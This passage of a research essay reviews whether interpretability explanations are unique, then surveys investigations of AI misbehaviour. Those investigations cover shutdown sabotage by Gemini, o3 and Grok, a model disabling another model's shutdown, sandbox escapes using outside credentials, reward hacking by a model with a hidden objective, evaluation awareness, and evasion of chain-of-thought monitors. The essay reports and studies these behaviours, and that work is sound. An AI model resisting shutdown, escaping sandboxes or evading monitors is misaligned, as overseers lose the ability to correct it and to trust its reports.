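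The skills also helped on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the average input score rose from 75.3% to 80.5% and the output score from 41.7% to 49.0%. This shows that the skills are not specific to Gemma, but the scoring method was the same. Some evidence from outside these tests suggests that DAFI's explanations are informative. When the team used them to choose features for steering Gemma's output towards a given concept, the results were 23.2% better on a summary measure than without selection. But this experiment didn't compare explanations from before and after the agent had learned its skills.

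Two further experiments could separate the accounts. The first would run the agent with and without its skills on networks whose components have known roles, such as those in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, and compare its explanations with those roles. The second would give DAFI the activating text of one feature and the promoted tokens of another. Almost any connection it found between them would be false, so the share of these pairs that passed the functional test would estimate the test's false-positive rate. If that share rose as the agent gained skills, the agent would have learned at least partly to pass the test.

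## Several explanations can pass the same tests

Held-back prompts and error budgets reduce the risk that a wrong explanation passes by luck, but they don't help choose between two different explanations that both fit the network's behaviour. Outputs alone often can't settle the choice, as with the XOR subcircuits. Internal tests are a natural next step, but recent studies have found that in many cases they can't settle it either.

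### Identifiability

Suppose a researcher wants to know the weights of two objects, $a$ and $b$, in a sealed box. Each weighing of the box gives

$$y = a + b + \text{error}$$

After a thousand weighings, the researcher may know that the total is very close to 10 kg. But the data fit 3 kg and 7 kg exactly as well as 5 kg and 5 kg, and another thousand weighings would not change this. Statisticians say that the total is identifiable from these data and the separate weights are not. In general, a parameter $\theta$ is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data:

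$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

The researcher could solve the problem by opening the box and weighing one object, which is a new kind of measurement. Or they could assume that the objects weigh the same, which makes 5 kg each the only possible answer. That answer is correct only if the assumption is true.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. An interpreter chooses some questions about the network, such as what it would output after a given intervention. They also choose which explanations are admissible, such as circuits, and how to measure error. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

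$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

where $\mu$ is how often each question $q$ comes up, $q(N)$ is the network's actual answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ is the distance between them. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one admissible $e$ has the lowest error. Asking fewer questions cannot make it identifiable, because every explanation that answered all of them correctly still does, and others may now join it.

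In the model with two redundant paths, A and B, suppose both paths copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either path carries a 1. The claim that the signal travels through A alone and the claim that it travels through B alone both pass a faithfulness test. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help to choose between them, because the two circuits are the same size and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

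A different intervention can distinguish these explanations. With X at 0, the interpreter sets A to 1 and leaves B unchanged. The output becomes 1, which refutes the claim that only B matters. Setting only B to 1 likewise refutes the claim that only A matters, leaving only the explanation with two routes. *Dead Salmons* calls this situation overdetermination, because several causes are each sufficient, and recommends richer interventions for it. When the problem is instead that explanations are flexible enough to fit limited data, as a powerful probe can be, the paper recommends restricting which explanations are allowed.

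### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own tests single out one explanation. They trained small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of $k$ neurons and one output per gate. At this size they could list the candidate explanations and test them one by one, using two strategies:

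1. **Find the circuit, then interpret it.** They ran each subnetwork alone and kept those with perfect accuracy. They then looked for a logic gate that matched the activations of each neuron, layer by layer. For example, a neuron that is active unless both inputs are 1 computes "not both".
2. **Posit the algorithm, then locate it.** They wrote down a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and searched for neurons that hold its intermediate results. They kept only alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, meaning that every swap changed the output as the formula predicts, and left out any alignment that a broader one already covered.

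Two explanations counted as incompatible if they described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The table gives the results for one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer.

| Strategy | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Circuit first | Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
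| Circuit first | Interpretations of all the circuits | 45,543 |
| Algorithm first | Algorithms that aligned perfectly, out of two tested | 2 |
| Algorithm first | Perfect alignments of those two algorithms | 159 |

For a second XOR network of the same size, they tested a fuller list of 56 formulas. All 56 compute XOR, so outputs alone could not have eliminated any of them. The internal test eliminated 52, and the remaining four aligned perfectly, in 12 different places in total.

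The interpretation counts overstate how many different explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second network. In the first interpretation, the output neuron computes "not P", where P and Q are the neurons that feed it. In the second interpretation, it computes "Q and not P". These gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on the four possible inputs. The 24 interpretations fall into six groups when sorted by the values they give the neurons on those inputs. The explanation is still not unique, but interpretations in the same group differ only about states that the network never enters on those inputs.

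The counts grew quickly with network size. As $k$ rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the team tested only circuits that dropped more than 30% of the network's components.

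Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of alignments hardly changed.

### Possible responses, and the objection about toy networks

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One response is to accept several explanations and judge each by whether it helps people predict or control the network. This works for someone who only wants predictions, but less well for someone who plans to delete a behaviour, because the neurons to delete may differ from one circuit to another.

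The obvious rule for reaching a unique explanation, preferring the smallest circuit, still left many candidates in these experiments, and it's hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different account. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, with a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They also mention a proposal by Vilas and colleagues, modelled on cognitive neuroscience, to validate each explanation with many kinds of evidence. Uniqueness may still be out of reach. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

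Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. An XOR network has only four inputs, so there are few cases in which rival explanations could differ, and it may have more neurons than it needs. A language model has to fit far more into its weights. The counts of explanations fell when a network learned several gates, which gives this objection some support.

Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But that part of the network has only ten neurons, so the count is weak evidence of how ambiguity changes with scale.

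Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, provide better evidence, because they searched for rivals in GPT-2 itself. Their method trains a mask that decides which connections to keep, by minimising

$$E + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 R + \lambda_3 O$$

Here $E$ is the subgraph's error on the task, $S$ grows with the number of connections it keeps, and $R$ grows with how much of the ability remains in the rest of the model. The last term, $O$, penalises any connection that an earlier subgraph used, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term.

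On the indirect object task, the search found two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each scored the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the prompts when all other connections were set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either, which is about twice what two random subgraphs of those sizes would share. As the team found more good subgraphs, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. The team also found a good subgraph with only three connections, and could still find good alternatives after ruling out any one of the three.

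Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 runs several distinct mechanisms for the task in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which mostly stay inactive until an ablation. But one of their results counts against this. When they removed only the first subgraph, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between the two names. The second subgraph gets every prompt right on its own, and 1,193 of its 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections it shares with the first subgraph are essential to it, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Either way, the two don't look like independent mechanisms running side by side in the intact model.

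The search selects subgraphs that perform well in isolation, so it may find routes that the intact model never uses. This matters less for a stopping rule, because two nearly separate subgraphs passed the same tests, whichever routes GPT-2 actually uses. An interpreter who had found only one of them would have had no warning that the other existed.

### Different circuits that perform alike

If two searches return different circuits, the model may use different mechanisms, or the searches may have picked different parts of the same one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tries to distinguish these possibilities by varying the inputs while keeping the task the same. A model reads a sequence of unrelated words whose last few repeat an earlier stretch, as in A B C D … A B C, and has to continue with D. The rule is the same for rare and common words. The researchers drew the words from four bands,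 grouped by their frequency in the training data, and added a mixed control condition.

They worked with five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To find a circuit, they used an automatic method that went through the model's connections and replaced each one's value with its value on a prompt without the repetition. If the output changed little, the method dropped that connection. They ran it three times per condition with fresh samples of words, which produced 75 circuits.

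The circuits looked specialised because those for different bands overlapped by an average of only 37% in the largest model, and those for rare words were larger in every model but the smallest. But overlap was also low between runs on the same band. In the largest model, 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs.

To find out whether the differences had any function, the researchers started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the additions for rare words really handled rare words, they should help mainly on rare words. The measure was

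$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the condition itself}}$$

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, for an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. Efficiency was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and a full circuit.

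High transfer is informative only if the method can also detect a real difference, so the researchers tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to recall an answer from a memorised table. In six of the networks, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Transfer efficiency in those six was −0.056, so connections for one rule did not help with the other. The researchers also repeated the main transfer test on subject–verb agreement and got efficiencies of 94% to 99%.

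The researchers conclude that circuits with different connections can be interchangeable in function. The transfer results and the control support this well for word frequency. A further test, in which they swapped internal states between bands, is less convincing. The output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in the larger models, but the best layers for the swap were late ones, such as layer 21 of 24, where the state may already contain the finished answer. A swap there shows that the models store answers in the same format for rare and common words, but not that they found the answers in the same way.

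The title's "one mechanism" is therefore a plausible but unproven reading. The researchers say their evidence supports two sources of variation, an unstable search and several equally good subgraphs, but they leave open whether the models also contain several independent pathways. Their method keeps or drops a connection at every position in the text at once, so it could miss bands that use the same connection at different positions.

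### How often two analysts would disagree

A stopping rule has to deal with explanations as people state them, and circuits with different connections might support the same stated explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how often the stated explanation changes when analysts make different but defensible choices. The paper's application is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst would file a contradictory one.

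Mahale fixed the settings, measures and pass marks in advance, a practice called pre-registration, and took every setting from published software. The experiment used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and varied the search objective, the type of ablation, the source of replacement values, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the prompt format and the random sample. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 52.3% of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved.

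The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of combinations that gave claim $c$, and $N$ is the total number of combinations. The result was 73.2%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that many components were involved, mostly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that a few components in late layers were responsible.

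Since circuits of different sizes almost automatically get different descriptions, Mahale also tried to remove the effect of size.

| Condition | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All choices vary | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric held fixed | 59.4% |
| Size removed from the claim | 57.3% |
| Size removed from the claim and held fixed | 27.1% |

Size therefore accounts for most of the disagreement. But the last figure also includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all led to the same claim. Without them, the rate at a fixed size would be about 45%.

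In the initial comparison, random circuits agreed with one another more often than discovered circuits did, with a flip rate of 67.7%. This happened because a random circuit with a thousand or more connections touches every component in the model, so all such circuits get the same description. Between circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The search therefore finds something about the model, but not enough for two analysts to count on reaching the same conclusion.

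Mahale proposes a rule for accepting a claim. If $\pi^*$ is the share of the most common claim and $\alpha$ is the tolerance for disagreement, the claim is acceptable if

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the combinations must give the same claim, but only 41.1% did. The coarsest wording that Mahale tried allowed just two possible claims, and the more common one still reached only 72.9%.

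An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide which settings are correct, but it measures agreement rather than truth. An analyst who allowed only circuits with at least 5,000 connections would get 100% agreement, but random circuits of that size also agree perfectly, so the agreement would not make the claim informative. The result also depends on what goes into the grid. Mahale gives every surviving combination equal weight, whereas real analysts would favour a few popular settings and might agree more often.

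The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it. The 73.2% is best read as a warning about this task and software, not an estimate for circuit analysis in general.

### Whether the last two studies conflict

Mahale presents the results as an answer to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. If different circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits in the grid agreed on 60.3% of examples, but circuits that are often right will agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

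$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.0146, which implies that chance alone would have given about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally unrelated.

The two studies measured different things.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, indirect objects |
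| What varied | The words in the prompts | The analyst's choices |
| Typical overlap between circuits | 37% to 79% | 4% (median) |
| Evidence about function | Gains in accuracy when connections move between conditions | Whether two circuits are right on the same examples |

Many of Mahale's circuits also perform poorly. The smallest averaged 51% accuracy, which is about chance if an answer counts as correct when the right name scores higher than the other one, as is usual for this task. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections. Such circuits were included because over half of the pool qualified on comprehensiveness, a metric that usually measures the damage from removing a circuit rather than what the circuit can do alone. Comparing two circuits that cannot do the task doesn't show whether two good circuits are interchangeable.

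Kappa was also close to zero for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, so weak circuits can't be the whole explanation. But the Pythia circuits might not have a much higher kappa, and could also look functionally unrelated by Mahale's standard. They agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and their average accuracy in the four larger models ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were independent.

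A low kappa between two accurate circuits means that they make different mistakes. Two imperfect extracts of the same mechanism could fail on different prompts, because the ablation that isolates a circuit may cause some of its mistakes. The circuits could also contain different mechanisms, and we cannot use kappa to distinguish the two cases.

The findings are compatible, and the disagreement is mainly about how to interpret them. One search method, applied to different words, can return circuits that work equally well across all the words. Several methods with different settings can return circuits that overlap very little and support contradictory claims. Showing a real conflict would require running both tests on the same circuits. To test whether the analysts had found different pieces of one mechanism, a researcher could take the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid, add the distinctive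 connections of one circuit to the core that several share, and see whether accuracy rises on the examples where the others fail.

### What a stopping rule has to add

If rivals are this easy to find, an interpreter who stops at the first explanation that passes is relying on luck, so the stopping rule should require a search for rivals before accepting an explanation. A version that takes little compute repeats the original search on fresh samples and with other defensible settings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select. A more demanding version penalises overlap with the circuits already found, as Chen and colleagues did. The 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or roughly ten hours each, so this is practical for a small model but may not be for a large one.

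Failing to find a rival explanation is limited evidence that none exists. If each independent search had a 14% chance of finding a rival, 20 searches would still find none about 5% of the time. The interpreter should therefore report how many searches they ran and how, instead of stating that no rival exists.

When two explanations pass the same tests, the next step is to find an input or intervention for which they predict different results. Faithfulness scores are a poor way to choose between them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size by their behaviour on held-out inputs and found that faithfulness often ranked the worse circuit higher. In one set of comparisons, this happened 24.4% of the time when the replacement values came from other inputs and 46.2% of the time when they were averages, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Held-out behaviour can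 help to separate rival explanations, but those that also match on held-out inputs require a new intervention, such as setting A to 1 while X is 0.

If no practical test can separate the explanations, the interpreter should report all of them. *Dead Salmons* recommends this over presenting an arbitrary one. A useful report also states what the explanations have in common. For the Pythia copying task, they all include previous token heads and induction heads, which together can copy a repeated sequence. An interpreter could accept that account of the copying and leave open which other connections help. Mahale's circuits support a much weaker conclusion, because 47.9% of them point mainly to early layers and 43.6% to late ones. For these circuits, the interpreter should leave open where the behaviour is located and name the analytic choices that change the answer.

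## Investigations of worrying behaviour in language models

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy up a software project, and the agent deletes the log of its own actions. The company wants to know whether the agent was hiding something. Nobody has mapped the full circuit of a model this size, and the developer may have to decide quickly whether to withdraw it. Investigators therefore usually compare a few possible explanations instead of tracing the whole mechanism. They can reasonably stop when all the remaining explanations would lead to the same decision.

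### Harmful aim, confusion or habit

The deleted log has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a harmful aim, such as concealing earlier misconduct. It may have misunderstood the instruction to "tidy up" as including the logs. Or training may have rewarded clearing out files so often that the agent does it out of habit, whatever the files contain. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that even behaviour that seems concerning is often compatible with benign explanations.

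| Account | If the instructions become clearer | If the setting changes | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | The behaviour may continue or take another form | It appears where it serves the aim, even in unfamiliar tasks | Signs of the aim come before the act, and suppressing them changes the act |
| Confusion | The behaviour stops | It stops when the instructions no longer conflict | The model represents the act as permitted or as part of the task |
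| Learned habit | The behaviour weakens or stays the same | It appears in settings that resemble training, even when it achieves nothing | Familiar features of the setting trigger the act, and information about its consequences has little effect |

These predictions overlap, because a model with a harmful aim might also obey a clear instruction if it predicts that someone will check. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that passing a finite set of tests cannot rule this out. The internal signs are also ambiguous, since a feature labelled "deception" may become active because the model is reading about deception rather than deceiving anyone.

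*Model Incrimination* tries to separate such accounts in six test environments. The investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, to find possible motives, then change the environment to test each one. They conclude that the model Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it is disposed towards less effort, which is closest to the habit account. But they could not confidently establish whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes.

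Nobody knows the true motive in these cases, so the investigators rely on independent experiments that point to the same answer. A related post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, rates changes to the prompt or environment as the best way to check a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change affected. For example, an instruction to keep all logs may correct a misunderstanding, but may also suggest to the model that someone will look at them.

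### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reported that several models sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial runs. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates whether such behaviour comes from a wish to survive or from conflicting instructions.

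The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems that it had to request one at a time. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. The model had not yet submitted its answers, so it could not both finish the task and accept the shutdown. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the next request.

| Version of the test | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
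|---|---|
| The opening instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| They tell the model to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| They add that this takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| They also warn that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The strict definition also counts harmless actions, such as saving its work or submitting early, as non-compliance, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In some runs of the second version, however, Gemini tried to rename the shutdown file or remove its permission to run. Whenever it failed to comply in that version, it mentioned completing the task or not losing progress in its written reasoning. This suggested that the conflict was the cause, which the last three versions tested. With the clarified instructions,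 o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their runs, over 500 each.

The last version is the most informative because it keeps the original instructions. A model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist after finishing the maths. The results from the clarified instructions are harder to interpret because those instructions both gave the shutdown priority and told the model to keep making requests. The second change was needed because Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands when it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore reflect better measurement.

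Google DeepMind ended its investigation after accepting ambiguous instructions as the explanation for the models' behaviour in this environment, and reported no measurements of activations. It left open whether the models also have a mild preference for self-preservation, which the environment was too noisy to measure. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* describes this as a common outcome, in which investigators find a flaw in the test instead of the model's motive.

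Palisade's own follow-up is harder to explain as simple confusion. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of runs, up from 93%, even though one of the prompts stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the wording it had written itself. The team took this as evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. That may be right, but an explanation based on confusion should also cover why such a clear instruction failed.

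A commenter on the study also objected that a model may reason that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, yet give an explicit order more weight. Even if clearer instructions make the model comply, it may still have reasoned this way. A defender of the study replied that protecting one assigned task is different from a general tendency to seek survival, and is enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that protecting one task is already the worry, because the same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

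Both sides agree about the data, but one is asking whether Gemini values its own survival and the other whether it will obstruct people to finish a task. This environment gives little reason to think Gemini values its survival, but it does provide evidence that Gemini will sometimes obstruct people to finish a task.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes later experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz that removed one source of conflict, since the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. In these experiments, Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown of another model in 99.7% of trials after a history of positive interactions with that model. Pressure to finish a task is a poor explanation for this. But the friendly history may itself have suggested what Gemini should do, so an obvious next test would vary only that history.

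### The auditing game with a hidden objective

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the organisers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, so they knew the answer in advance, and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. The model exploited systematic errors in reward models and concealed this (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). A reward model is an automatic grader that developers train on human ratings and then use to train a language model. If the grader overrates some irrelevant detail, a model with this objective will include the detail even when it makes the answer worse.

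The teams had to determine whether the model had one aim or a collection of habits, since training could have rewarded each odd behaviour separately. But a model that aims to please its grader should also exploit errors that it learned about but was never rewarded for exploiting. The organisers had confirmed that their model did this.

Three of the four teams found the objective that the organisers had created. These three had access to the weights and the training data, and their methods included behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, this result does not show that the internal tests caused their success. The organisers could compare each team's account with the true objective, but investigators ordinarily have to stop without a known answer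 to check against.

It is unclear how far this success extends to aims that nobody planted. Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with various implanted behaviours. An AI agent that audited them did best with behavioural tools, although tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped. The agent also found behaviours more easily when developers had implanted them through written descriptions than through demonstrations. The model in the original game had learned about the grader's errors from such descriptions, so it may have been an easy case.

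### Destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview sometimes acted too aggressively, although nobody had deliberately trained it to cause damage. In April 2026, Anthropic examined the internal causes in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a model.

During training, an automatic system began searching for features associated with concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). According to *Section 4b*, hugobowne's online summary of the card, the system flagged transcripts in which one of these features was active at or above the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

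In one flagged case, the model proposed getting around a restriction by emptying files instead of deleting them. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, reports that a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active at words such as "dishonest". This is some evidence against the model having been confused, because a model that thinks an action is fine has little reason to represent it as wrong. But the feature may only have been responding to the word "dishonest", and its activity alone does not show that it influenced the decision.

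Interventions gave stronger evidence about the destructive actions. Anthropic amplified activation directions it associated with emotions and rigour. Amplifying positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, while amplifying negative emotions or rigour did the opposite. Less deliberation would not obviously make a model more destructive if it were carefully pursuing harm, so the results fit a habit of acting too quickly better. However, a model could also have a harmful aim that it usually decides against acting on when it deliberates.

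The investigation stopped after finding a factor that changes the behaviour, well before identifying a circuit. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a direction associated with cheerfulness may also represent confidence or a casual style. To separate these, Anthropic could amplify confidence alone and check whether the destructive actions still increase. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model considered internal analysis alongside experience with earlier models, the monitoring of training, and the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing its reasoning down.

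### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results may not carry over to ordinary use. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In the study by Google DeepMind, 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% among the non-compliant runs in which the instructions had told Gemini to comply. Some of its resistance may have been an attempt to solve what it took to be a puzzle.

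A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, so developers also look for internal signs. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used one network to describe the model's activations in ordinary language and a second that tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, and the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that other methods supported these findings. That support matters because training rewards the descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true.

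According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, internal analysis suggested that Claude Mythos Preview privately suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 29% and the 43% are not comparable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic obtained the later figures. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or higher counted, and these required a link between the model's suspicion that it was being tested and a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with any suspicion could therefore be well above 43%.

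cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A choice influenced by suspicion could be harmless, such as pointing out that a scenario looks artificial, or it could be a decision to refuse something the model would otherwise do. Only the second kind makes a safety test misleading.

Developers can study how a model's internal signs of being tested affect its behaviour. They find a direction in the activations associated with being tested, reduce it while the model runs, and repeat the tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in its behavioural audits and in tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge, among others. When Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in recent earlier models. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model.

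If a model behaves worse when its direction for "this is a test" is suppressed, the suppression may have revealed what the model does when it does not represent its situation as a test, or it may have damaged something else. For example, the direction could overlap with one for "this situation calls for care", and removing both would make almost any model behave worse. Interventions can also push activations outside their normal range.

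Suppressing random directions with the same strength is a useful control. Suppose deception rises from 2% to 9% when a developer suppresses the test direction, but also rises to 6% when the developer suppresses random directions instead. Then only 3 of the 7 percentage points are specific to the test direction, and some of those may still come from its overlap with caution.

Researchers can estimate how much test awareness would be needed to explain a good result, even without suppressing that awareness. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger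 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 was also the most suspicious of being tested, so its lower rate may reflect either better behaviour or more frequent recognition of the tests.

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never escapes when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 43% of these scenarios, as in the audits, its escape rate in the rest would be 3.1% / 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still far below Mythos 5.1's 21%. For awareness alone to explain the drop, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 85% of the scenarios. This is possible, since the scenarios were unusual and 43% may be an underestimate, and Anthropic could check it by measuring awareness in the sandbox tests.

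### Written reasoning as a source of evidence

A model's chain of thought can show which goal the model mentions, which instruction it misread and whether it treats the prompt as a possible test. Google DeepMind and *Model Incrimination* both used chains of thought to find hypotheses quickly. But the model produces this text, so it is neither a direct record of the computation nor a purely external fact about the final answer. The text can omit the real reason or give a better-sounding one.

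*Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number that it was supposed to guess. When the investigators continued the conversation and asked the model about its action, it called the action legitimate 80% of the time, but it never did so when they showed it the same transcript as someone else's. The model's defence of its action is therefore poor evidence of what it "believed" when it opened the file.

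Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compare written reasoning with evidence from circuits. They call a chain of thought unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Their method has four steps:

1. In each sentence of the reasoning, select a few important tokens. These are tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement changes the sentence or what follows.
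2. Trace which internal features contributed to the model's predictions at those tokens, and summarise the resulting circuit as a list of numbers.
3. Represent the displayed sentence by the model's average activations at one middle layer.
4. Link the sentences into two graphs, one for the circuits and one for the displayed reasoning, and measure the distance between the graphs. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

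The researchers tested this on answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to questions in logic, general knowledge, algebra and biology. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 78%, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text alone. The advantage was large for logic and general knowledge but only a few points for algebra. Measured by distance, reasoning made up to justify an answer already chosen differed mostly in the content of its steps, while reasoning with broken links to the question or answer differed mostly in how the steps connected.

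These results don't show that the method detects the model's true reasons. People assigned the labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, and the researchers trained the method to reproduce those labels. If a chain of thought were false but convincing, the human label could be wrong, and the method would learn to repeat the mistake. The comparison is also less independent than it seems, because the representation of the displayed text comes from the same model's activations. A better test would use models with planted reasons, so that investigators know which explanations are false.

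The method can help investigators decide which transcripts to examine more closely. At 78% accuracy, it makes too many errors to determine on its own whether a model has misbehaved. It also requires access to the model's activations, and Shen and colleagues have not tested it on agents that take actions.

Written reasoning may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its chain of thought better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can often evade such monitoring too, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so, according to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic, by contrast, considers Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning a good reflection of what the model does next. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitoring the text misses any reasoning that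 never appears there, and that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

An investigator should therefore give some of a model's statements more weight than others. An explicit plan to cause harm, followed by the planned action, is strong evidence even if the text is an imperfect record of the model's reasoning. A harmless explanation is weaker evidence, because either a confused model or one with a harmful aim could write it.

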